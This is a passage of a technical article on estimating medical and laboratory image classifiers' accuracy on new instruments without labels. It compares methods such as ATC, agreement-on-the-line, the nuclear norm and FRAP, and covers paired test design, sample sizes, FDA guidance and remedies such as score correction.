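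Average thresholded confidence (ATC) comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*:

1. Measure the classifier's error on labelled source images, for example 10%.
2. Set a threshold so that 10% of the source images have a confidence below it.
3. Count the target images below the same threshold. If 24% fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 76%.

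ATC counts every prediction above the threshold as right and every prediction below it as wrong. Neither is quite true, so the real error rate is

error = share below the threshold + confident errors − unsure correct answers

Confident errors are wrong predictions above the threshold, and unsure correct answers are right predictions below it. Both are measured as shares of all images. ATC sets the threshold so that the two shares are equal on the source data, and assumes that they stay equal on the target data. Suppose 8% of the target images are unsure correct answers. If 8% are also confident errors, the estimate of 76% is exact. If the new instrument raises the share of confident errors to 20%, the real accuracy is 64%, but ATC still predicts 76%.

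All three methods fail on the earlier invented example of four slides on two scanners. The second scanner raises every predicted probability of high grade, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, while mean confidence rises from 66% to 69%. DoC would predict an accuracy above 100%. ATC would predict 100%, because every confidence on the second scanner is above the lowest confidence on the first.

### Agreement between networks

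Accuracy on the line could be used to estimate the target accuracy of any network whose source accuracy is known, but fitting the line requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a way to fit it without those labels. For many pairs of networks, they measured how often the two networks predict the same class on source data and on target data. After the probit transformation, this agreement often followed a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy.

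The procedure, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Run several networks on the source and target images.
2. For each pair, compute the share of images on which the two networks agree, separately for source and target.
3. Transform these shares with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. Insert each network's source accuracy into the same line.

For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of source images and 82% of target images, and another pair agrees on 80% and 64%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.99 and an intercept of −0.47, which gives a predicted target accuracy of about 79% for a network with 90% source accuracy. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement between each network and every other network, and needs at least three networks.

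The method assumes that the two lines coincide. The next table compares them for some of the datasets:

| Target data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
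| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue tiles (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either, so a laboratory can check without labels whether to expect a useful estimate. The confidence methods have no such check. But small differences between the agreement and accuracy lines can make the estimate inaccurate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy for a network with 95% source accuracy, while the accuracy line gives 83.5%.

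The match between the agreement and accuracy lines has been observed across datasets but not proven, and it held only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes and intercepts. The match could also fail for networks that rely on the same misleading cue, because they would agree on wrong answers. A laboratory does not need to train many separate networks to use the method. With saved versions of a single network from different stages of its training, ALine-D had an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

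Baek, Jiang and colleagues compared ALine-D with the confidence methods. The table gives the average absolute difference between predicted and measured target accuracy, in percentage points:

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 8.23 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| RxRx1 (cells from other experimental batches) | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 2.46 |
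| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 |

ATC was slightly better on ImageNetV2 (an error of 1.1 points compared with 2.1), but it did poorly for networks with low target accuracy, which are the ones a laboratory most needs to identify. On Camelyon17, where the new images come from another hospital, even the best method was off by more than five points on average.

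### What wrong source labels do to the estimates

Every method so far except average confidence uses the measured source accuracy, so wrong labels in the source test set distort the estimate. The size of this effect comes from a calculation with invented numbers, not from a reported result.

Suppose that 8% of the source test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes, and that there are many classes. A classifier that is right on 90% of the images then scores 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so its measured error is 17.2% instead of 10%. ATC raises the threshold until 17.2% of the source images fall below it, which also puts more target images below it.

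How many more depends on how confidence is distributed. This example assumes that, on a suitable scale, confidence follows a normal curve of the same width for source and target. The old threshold cut off 10% of the source curve and 24% of the target curve, so it was 1.28 standard deviations below the source mean and 0.71 below the target mean. The means are therefore about 0.58 standard deviations apart. The new threshold is 0.95 standard deviations below the source mean, which puts it 0.37 below the target mean, and it cuts off 36% of the target curve. The predicted accuracy falls from 76% to 64%.

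Here is the same calculation for the other examples above:

| Method | Prediction with correct source labels | Prediction with 8% wrong source labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 82% |
| DoC | 78% | 71% |
| ATC | 76% | 64% |
| ALine-S | 79% | 68% |

ATC's estimate falls by more than the share of wrong labels, because a larger share of target scores than source scores lies near the threshold. Wrong labels don't change the line in ALine-S, which is fitted without labels, but they do change the source accuracy that goes into it.

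Equally noisy target labels would hide only part of the error in ATC's estimate. If the true target accuracy is 76% and 8% of the target labels are also wrong, the measured target accuracy is about 70%, six points above ATC's estimate. The estimate is less biased if the classifier repeats some of the wrong labels, as ImageNet networks do, because label noise then lowers its measured source accuracy less.

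### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, the largest comparison, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets, 27 of images and two of text. For each dataset, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well a method's scores ranked the models by true accuracy. This correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

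Besides ATC, DoC and agreement on the line, the benchmark includes these methods:

- Neighbourhood invariance checks how often the predicted class stays the same when a program slightly alters the image.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the target predictions are from the class frequencies of the source data. COTT is a version with a threshold.
- The nuclear norm is high when predictions are confident and spread over many classes.
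- The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Nuclear norm | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digital distortions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.986 | 0.260 | 0.323 |
| RxRx1 | 0.983 | 0.979 | −0.538 | 0.979 | 0.882 | 0.863 |
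| fMoW | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.299 | 0.955 | 0.716 | 0.678 |
| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.618 | 0.103 | 0.273 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.355 | −0.062 | 0.440 | 0.438 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.747 |
| CheXpert, ill women only | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

Agreement had or tied for the highest correlation on 12 of the 29 datasets, including the repeated collections of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ATC did best on satellite images, cells from other batches and iWildCam. COTT did best on sketches and two sets of digital distortions, and neighbourhood invariance did best on ImageNet-A.

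None of the ten methods was effective on iWildCam or TerraInc, where the target photographs come from cameras at new locations, or on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Nine were effective on the distorted CIFAR images, which earlier studies had used most. A method's success on digital distortions is therefore poor evidence that it will work on images from a new camera.

On Camelyon17, agreement ranked the models in almost the reverse of their true order, although ALine-D had the smallest average error on that dataset in the earlier comparison. The two studies used different networks, and a method can have a small average error and still rank models in the wrong order. COT did best on Camelyon17, at 0.796. One likely reason is that networks often fail on two-class problems by putting nearly all images into one class, and COT detects the unusual class frequencies even when the network is confident.

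The same property makes COT less reliable when class frequencies change. The CheXpert target contains only X-rays of ill women, so the correct label is always "ill". COT assumes the source frequencies, so it underestimates the accuracy of a network that labels every image correctly. This row tests one patient group and provides little evidence about the effect of changing the X-ray machine.

The benchmark also appears to underrate DoC. Yu and colleagues describe its score as the difference in confidence, without the source accuracy. That score would rank networks by how much accuracy they lose rather than by their accuracy on the new data. DoC's correlation on RxRx1 was −0.738 in the benchmark, but its average error on the same dataset was only 0.75 points in the comparison by Baek, Jiang and colleagues.

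### Confidence combined with the spread of predictions

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier should be confident about single images and should also spread its predictions over the classes. They found that the nuclear norm combines the two best. The program writes the predicted probabilities for N images and K classes into a table P with N rows and K columns and computes

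score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(N, K) · N)

The singular values measure how much the table varies along independent directions. With four images and two classes, a classifier that assigns two images to each class with complete certainty scores 1. If it assigns all four images to the same class with complete certainty, it scores 0.71, although its average confidence is still 100%. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image, it scores 0.5.

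When Deng and colleagues ranked models on Camelyon17, the correlation was 0.772 for the nuclear norm, 0.111 for ATC and 0.046 for DoC. These results match ODP-Bench's finding that the spread of predictions is more informative than confidence on those tissue tiles.

On ImageNetV2, however, the nuclear norm's correlation was 0.939 in Deng and colleagues' study but only 0.260 in ODP-Bench, while ATC's was 0.99 in both. The studies used different collections of models. ATC's result may have been more stable because ATC sets its threshold separately for each model, whereas the nuclear norm doesn't correct for models that are consistently overconfident or underconfident.

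The nuclear norm is also a score rather than an accuracy, so converting it to percentage points requires other datasets with known accuracy. It became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one. Real collections are often far more imbalanced than that, as in the plankton samples from the Baltic Sea. Average confidence and DoC were much more reliable under such imbalance.

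### Learning where the classifier is usually right

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate the chance that each prediction is right from the classifier's logits, its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Their program places a number of anchors among the logits of labelled source images. Each anchor j has a position a_j, a strength p_j and a decay rate v_j, which the program learns by predicting whether the classifier was right. The influence on an image with logits z is

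I(z) = Σ_j p_j · exp(−v_j² · d(z, a_j)²)

Here d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A strength above zero marks a region where the classifier is usually right, and a strength below zero marks one where it is usually wrong. The program converts I(z) into a probability and averages that probability over the target images. If an image is too far from every anchor, the program treats the classifier's prediction as a guess. The method therefore assumes that, within a given region of logits, the classifier is equally likely to be right on both instruments.

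The table gives average errors in percentage points:

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 | 7.84 | 4.59 | 6.20 | 4.19 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-10 with digital distortions | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 with digital distortions | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
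| MNIST-M (altered handwritten digits) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 (objects from three sources) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |

ALSA's advantage is largest where the older methods fail badly, but ATC was better on ImageNetV2 and both sets of distortions. Liu and colleagues attribute ALSA's gains to information lost when logits are converted to probabilities, especially differences in magnitude. But the cosine distance ALSA uses also ignores magnitude. In a two-class problem, the logits (1, 2) and (5, 10) point in the same direction, so they get the same estimate, although their confidences are 73% and 99%. The gains may come mainly from learning a separate pattern for each class.

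### Asking a foundation model for a second opinion

All these methods rely on networks trained on the source data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, also consult a foundation model, either CLIP or SigLIP, which is another image-text model. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. The foundation model compares each target image with the class names, and the program rescales its probabilities until they resemble the classifier's as closely as possible.
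2. For each image, the program averages the two sets of probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident model.
3. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the products. A low sum means that the classifier disagrees with the average or is unsure.
4. It sets a threshold on the source data as ATC does, and the share of target images below it is the predicted error.

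Li and colleagues assume covariate shift and an unchanged list of classes. They tested FRAP in 18 settings, with networks from several stages of training:

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed scaling | 5.65 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| COT | 7.65 |
| FRAP with random answers in place of the foundation model | 8.10 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
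| CLIP's answers used as the correct labels | 10.32 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| DoC | 12.70 |

CLIP improved the estimate by only about 1.6 points over random answers, so much of the estimate's accuracy must come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold. FRAP's advantage over COTT is also small and uneven. On CIFAR-10's natural variants, FRAP with CLIP was off by 2.1 points and COTT by 12.0, but on handwritten digits FRAP was off by 12.4 points and DoC by 2.0.

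Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the foundation model handles the subject matter. Their tests covered photographs, digits and satellite images but no microscope or medical images, on which a general model such as CLIP is likely to perform worse. They suggest developing specialised reference models.

### Confident errors on a new instrument

These estimates are least reliable when a new instrument makes the classifier wrong without making it less confident. Yu and colleagues suggest that most methods fail on CelebA for this reason. Most blond people in its training images are women, and the networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. The methods still worked when the team divided PACS by class, which creates subgroups without such a misleading cue. A classifier could be misled in the same way if one scanner supplied most of the cancers in its training set.

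Even a good estimate of overall accuracy might also miss a serious failure in one class. On the second microscope in COOS-7, DeepLoc missed nearly a third of the early endosomes. With seven equally common classes, the fall in accuracy on this class lowers overall accuracy by only 4.4 points, which is less than the average estimation error of every method in the comparison on Camelyon17.

An alarm may seem easier to build than an exact estimate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed one for classifiers that keep adapting to unlabelled target images. It flags predictions with low confidence and computes a lower limit on the error, which for simple right-or-wrong scoring is essentially

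target error ≥ share of target images flagged − share of source images flagged although correct

If the program flags 24% of target images, and 5% of source images were flagged but correct, the target error is at least 19%. The alarm goes off when this minimum, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. In the experiments, the method reliably detected rising error and raised no false alarms.

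The limit holds if the share of correct but unsure answers on the target data is no larger than that share on the source data plus the share of confident errors on the target data. Confident errors make this condition easier to meet, but the limit does not count them. If a new microscope makes the classifier confidently wrong on a fifth of the images and the share of flagged images stays the same, the alarm does not go off. The alarm's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, so it does not rule out missed failures like this one.

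### Changes in labelling leave no trace in the outputs

None of these methods can detect annotation shift. In the Cambridge study by Fytas and colleagues, the classifiers' scores for consolidation depended on whether the labels came from the images or the reports. The X-rays were the same, so any label-free method would have given the same accuracy estimate for both sets of labels.

At best, these methods estimate how often a classifier would match labels made by the source's rules, but a new hospital's radiologists may follow different rules. Using CLIP does not solve this problem, because CLIP learned class names from captions and has no information about how the new hospital uses them.

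## How should a classifier be tested before use with a new instrument?

A laboratory needs some labelled images from a new instrument before relying on a classifier with it, because accuracy estimates made without labels can miss changes in labelling and errors the classifier makes with high confidence. It needs far fewer labelled images if it also images the same specimens on the old instrument.

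The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers advice on such tests for medical software. Its guidance document *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations and was still a draft in July 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA plans to issue a final version, which is on the lower-priority B-list of an FDA agenda. Much of the advice applies equally well to laboratory microscopes and plankton cameras.

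### The test, step by step

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down the classifier's version, its decision threshold, the measures to report and the largest acceptable loss. A team that chooses these afterwards can easily pick the ones that look best. The FDA likewise wants the analysis plan in advance and no adjustment of the model in the light of the test results.

2. Keep whole devices, sites and dates out of training, and report the results for each separately. A random split puts images from the same day or plate on both sides. The test should also include new days on the old device, which show how much of a loss comes from the date alone, as in COOS-7. The FDA says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

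3. Take the target images as they will arrive in routine use, including the poor ones. The FDA describes two imaginary phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as low quality and scores better, because many of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. The remedy is to count the rejections and also calculate the worst case, in which every rejected image is an error. An app that rejects 10% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest then scores 85.5%.

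4. Image the same specimens on both devices, in random order and close together in time, so that the specimens are equally difficult on both. Image some of them twice on the same device as well, because some answers will change even between two pictures from one camera. For patients, a second X-ray may mean too much radiation, and then only separate samples are possible.

5. Have two people label each specimen without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's, and a third settle the disagreements. A labeller who sees the prediction may simply accept it, and the rate of disagreement shows how far the labels can be trusted. If a biopsy or a pure culture can supply the label, so much the better. Where the new site has its own annotators, both groups should label part of the sample, as in the crossed design described earlier.

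6. Report sensitivity for each class, and check calibration by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the predictions were right. Average accuracy would have hidden most of DeepLoc's failure on early endosomes, and a steady AUC can hide a threshold that no longer suits the device.

7. Repeat the test after any change of hardware or software. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, imitated a software update by sharpening the mammograms from one scanner. This immediately upset the balance between the classifier's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of images without cancer that it clears. A laboratory can keep a set of labelled specimens to image again after each change. Between tests, label-free estimates can serve as an alarm.

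### How many specimens the test needs

Suppose a laboratory images 400 specimens on both the old device and the new one. The classifier labels both images correctly for 330 specimens, only the old device's image for 30, only the new device's image for 10, and neither image for the remaining 30. Its accuracy is therefore 90% on the old device and 85% on the new one.

Only the specimens with conflicting results affect the difference. Let b be the number right only on the old device, c the number right only on the new one, and n the number of specimens:

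loss = (b − c) / n = (30 − 10) / 400 = 5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(40 − 1) / 400 ≈ 1.56 points

95% margin = 1.96 × 1.56 ≈ 3.1 points

The loss is probably between 1.9 and 8.1 points. A laboratory that can accept a loss of 10 points may use the classifier with the new instrument, but one that can accept only 1 point should not. If the limit is 3 points, the result is inconclusive, and the laboratory needs to test more specimens.

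With two separate samples of 400, one for each device, the same accuracies give a wider margin:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂) = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 2.33 points

95% margin = 1.96 × 2.33 ≈ 4.6 points

Matching the paired test's precision would take about 890 specimens per device. Even then, one device's sample might contain harder specimens than the other's, and larger samples would not remove that error. The FDA gives the same reason for comparing a diagnostic device with its alternative, such as a clinician, on the same patients.

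Pairing narrows the margin because a specimen that is hard to classify on one device is usually hard on the other. In the example, the two devices' results conflict for 10% of specimens. If errors on the two devices were unrelated, the results would conflict for 22%, and the paired margin would be no narrower than the unpaired one.

To plan a test, the laboratory can estimate the share of conflicting results d and the loss Δ from a small pilot, then choose the margin m that it wants:

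n = (1.96 / m)² × (d − Δ²)

With d = 10% and Δ = 5 points, a margin of 3 points requires about 420 specimens, a margin of 2 points about 940, and a margin of 1 point about 3,750.

The counts b and c are worth reporting as well as the difference. If both were 30, accuracy would be the same on the two devices, but the classifier would be right on only one of them for 15% of specimens. Average accuracy hid such disagreements in the phone experiment by Cidon and colleagues.

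Results for single classes are much less certain. If the 400 specimens are divided equally among seven classes, each class has about 57, and a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A test of this size can detect a 30-point fall like DeepLoc's on early endosomes, but not a 5-point fall. The laboratory can add specimens of rare or important classes if it weights each class by its true frequency when calculating overall accuracy.

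All of these formulas assume independent specimens, which cells from the same well are not. If N images come in groups of k, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the equivalent number of independent images is

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 4,000 cells, ten per well and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 1,430. The FDA mentions an alternative, the bootstrap, which recalculates the loss for many random resamples of the data. Each resample must be drawn from whole patients, slides or plates rather than single images.

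### A plankton camera that nobody changed

Accuracy can fall steeply in the field even when the instrument stays the same. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, trained networks on ZooLake2.0, a set of 29,499 images in 35 classes from an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. They used a random 15% of the images as the ordinary test set. For a more realistic test, they took images from ten other days, spread evenly over five hours of each day, and labelled up to 1,000 random images per day by hand.

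MobileNet, a small convolutional network, correctly classified 92% of the ordinary test images but only 77% of the images from the ten days. The camera, its position and its depth were the same throughout. The ten days fell in a two-year gap between training dates, so the camera's ageing is unlikely to explain the drop.

To find out whether changed class frequencies were responsible, the team calculated the accuracy that they alone would produce:

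expected accuracy = Σ_y (share of class y in the target data) × (sensitivity for class y in the source data)

In the earlier example with nine early endosomes for each Golgi, the expected accuracy was 72.8%. If the measured accuracy were 65%, the other 7.8 points of loss would have to come from changes in the images or labels. On the lake images, measured accuracy was consistently below expected accuracy by about as much as the overall loss, so most of the loss came from changes within the classes. The share of cropped or blurred images was about the same as before.

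Some of the loss may come from how people chose the training images. Chen and colleagues point out that dataset makers may look for rare species and leave out junk or doubtful images, whereas a random sample from an ordinary day includes everything. They added junk images to the training data to reduce this difference, but could not be sure that this removed it.

The next table shows what helped BEiT, a vision transformer that did better than MobileNet. The team chose the targeted augmentation by measuring which image properties were associated with the largest losses, then randomly varied colour, blur, size and shape during training.

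| Change to BEiT | Accuracy on the ten days | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | None |
| Targeted augmentation | 79.3% | Little |
| Average over four rotations of each image | 79.5% | 4 times as much per image |
| Average over three trained networks | 82.1% | 3 times as much for training and per image |
| All three | 82.9% | 3 times as much for training, 12 times per image |

The best version recovered about 6 of the 15 points that MobileNet had lost. That figure is probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues used the same ten days to choose among the versions and to measure the recovery, and they say a fair figure would require new days. A laboratory that tries several remedies should keep part of its target sample untouched for the final test.

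In many of the remaining errors, the classifier confused "rotifers" with "unknown", the class for objects that the experts could not identify. Some of the "unknown" objects may have been rotifers that the experts were not sure enough to label as such, in which case the classifier was right to call them rotifers.

Matching the images' colour statistics to those of the training set did not help. Leaving uncertain images unclassified raised precision, the share of assigned labels that are right. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network classified 63% of the images, and its average precision over the classes rose from 0.78 to 0.92. But its average sensitivity fell from 0.82 to 0.64, which matters if the aim is to count every species.

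The results by day also show why accuracy alone is not enough. On one day, most of the particles belonged to the class "filament", which MobileNet recognised well, so its accuracy was high even though its average F1 score over the classes was low.

### What the remedies cost and gain

If the test shows an unacceptable drop in performance, a laboratory can retrain the classifier or correct its outputs. In their 2024 study of medical scanners, Guo and colleagues added images from the target scanner to the training data. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, added only artificial noise to the training X-rays, so they needed no target images. Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself.

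| Remedy | What it requires | Measured effect on target data |
|---|---|---|
| Target images as 10 to 50% of the training set (Guo and colleagues) | Labelled target images, retraining | Little change for CT, a noticeable gain in some cases for prostate MRI |
| Noise in training images (Mai and Hall) | Retraining | AUC up by 0.03 to 0.05; accuracy up by 8 points with one pair of sources, between −0.6 and +2.5 points with three others |
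| Score correction (Roschewitz and colleagues) | About 250 to 1,000 unlabelled cases per scanner | Large gain on one new scanner, restored balance but no overall gain on two others |

The most direct remedy is to add images from the target instrument to the training data, but somebody must label them. Guo and colleagues tried target shares of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, duplicating target images when they had too few. On CT, there was little lost accuracy to regain. For prostate MRI, they report that networks trained on Siemens scans already transferred well and that those trained on other makes benefited from added images. But in their main results, the Siemens-trained networks transferred far worse than the others. The study therefore supports adding target images for MRI in general, but does not show which networks need them. The added images should also cover every class, because if the new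 scanner supplies mostly tumour images, the network can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the tumour.

Noise takes almost no effort to add. Mai and Hall got their best result with it when they trained a classifier on only 509 X-rays, from two related Spanish collections, to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. On X-rays from four other sources, noise raised the average AUC over 31 training runs from 0.827 to 0.879 and accuracy from 71.4% to 79.2%.

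In their data, however, all the COVID-19 images came from different collections than the pneumonia images, in both training and testing, so a network could do well partly by recognising where an image came from. When the network was trained on one German and one American collection, its accuracy on other sources was about 72% with or without noise, but it recognised only 12% of the COVID-19 cases. These results are weak evidence that noise helps a classifier recognise disease.

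Guo and colleagues found that Gaussian noise never helped on another scanner and made results worse on the original one too. The strength of the noise may explain the disagreement with Mai and Hall, whose Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The weakest noise Guo and colleagues used had a standard deviation of 1. If they added it after rescaling each image to a standard deviation of 1, which is not stated, the noise was as strong as the contrast in the image.

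Score correction is cheaper than retraining and needs no labels. Roschewitz and colleagues assume that the new scanner shifts the scores but leaves the order of the cases largely intact. Their program replaces each score s from the new scanner with the score that has the same rank on the old one:

corrected score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of scores on the new scanner are at or below 0.6, and 90% on the old scanner are at or below 0.4, the program converts a score of 0.6 from the new scanner to 0.4. This keeps the cases in the same order, so AUC does not change.

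They trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer, set its threshold on a Hologic scanner, and tested it on three other makes. They combined sensitivity and specificity in Youden's index, which is their sum minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1:

| New scanner | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
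| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Siemens and GE scanners, the correction moved sensitivity and specificity back towards the intended balance by raising one and lowering the other. On one new scanner, it also reduced the average calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the original device's 0.13. The correction cannot make the probabilities more accurate than they were on the original device.

These networks date from 2023, but the pathology foundation models tested on five scanners in 2026 had the same problem, and robust fine-tuning did not reliably solve it.

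### When a remedy hides a fault

Score correction makes the new scanner's scores match the old distribution, whatever caused the difference. The correction is therefore wrong if the patient population has changed.

In an invented example, 10% of patients at the old hospital are ill, and the classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 18% of patients, half of them correctly. At a new hospital, 30% of patients are ill, and the new scanner does not change the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Without correction, the classifier flags 34% of all patients, made up of 27% who are ill and 7% who are healthy. The correction brings the share flagged back to 18%. Even if all of those patients are ill, the classifier finds only 18 of every 30 ill patients, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60% or less. Monitoring only the corrected scores would not reveal this, because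 the share flagged looks normal.

The same can happen when a scanner blurs small tumours so much that the classifier can't detect them. The corrected scores still look like those from the old scanner, but they separate ill from healthy patients less well. Monitoring should therefore use the uncorrected scores.

Roschewitz and colleagues warn against correcting a shift automatically when its cause is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can check for other causes. If the laboratory knows the new share of ill patients, it can select a set of old cases with the same share and use their scores as the reference.

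Corrections of class counts can fail in the opposite way, by assuming that only the frequencies have changed. Plankton researchers often want to know how common a species is, and Chen and colleagues tested a standard adjustment for this. Let q be the share of images that the classifier assigns to a species, r its sensitivity on source data, and f the share of other species' images that it wrongly assigns to that species:

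adjusted share = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose r = 90%, f = 5%, and the species makes up 20% of the target images. The classifier assigns 22% of images to the species, and the adjustment gives the correct 20%. If sensitivity falls to 70% on the new images, the classifier assigns only 18%, and the adjustment lowers this to 15%, further from the true 20%. In the lake data, none of the adjusted counts outperformed the raw counts, as expected when the images within each class have changed.

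A smaller gap between source and target results can also be misleading, because the gap shrinks when source results get worse. With training images from another pair of collections, one Spanish and one American, noise cut Mai and Hall's AUC gap from 0.233 to 0.077. About two thirds of the reduction came from the source AUC falling from 0.895 to 0.790, and the rest came from a higher target AUC. A test of any remedy should therefore report the source and target results as well as the gap.

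Correcting medical software changes the product, which may require the regulator's agreement. In the United States, a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device that follows such a plan does not need a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. For the original product, the FDA's draft guidance recommends that the labelling list the compatible imaging devices or their specifications, list acceptable settings, and report performance by type of equipment, which lets a hospital check whether the tests covered its own scanner.
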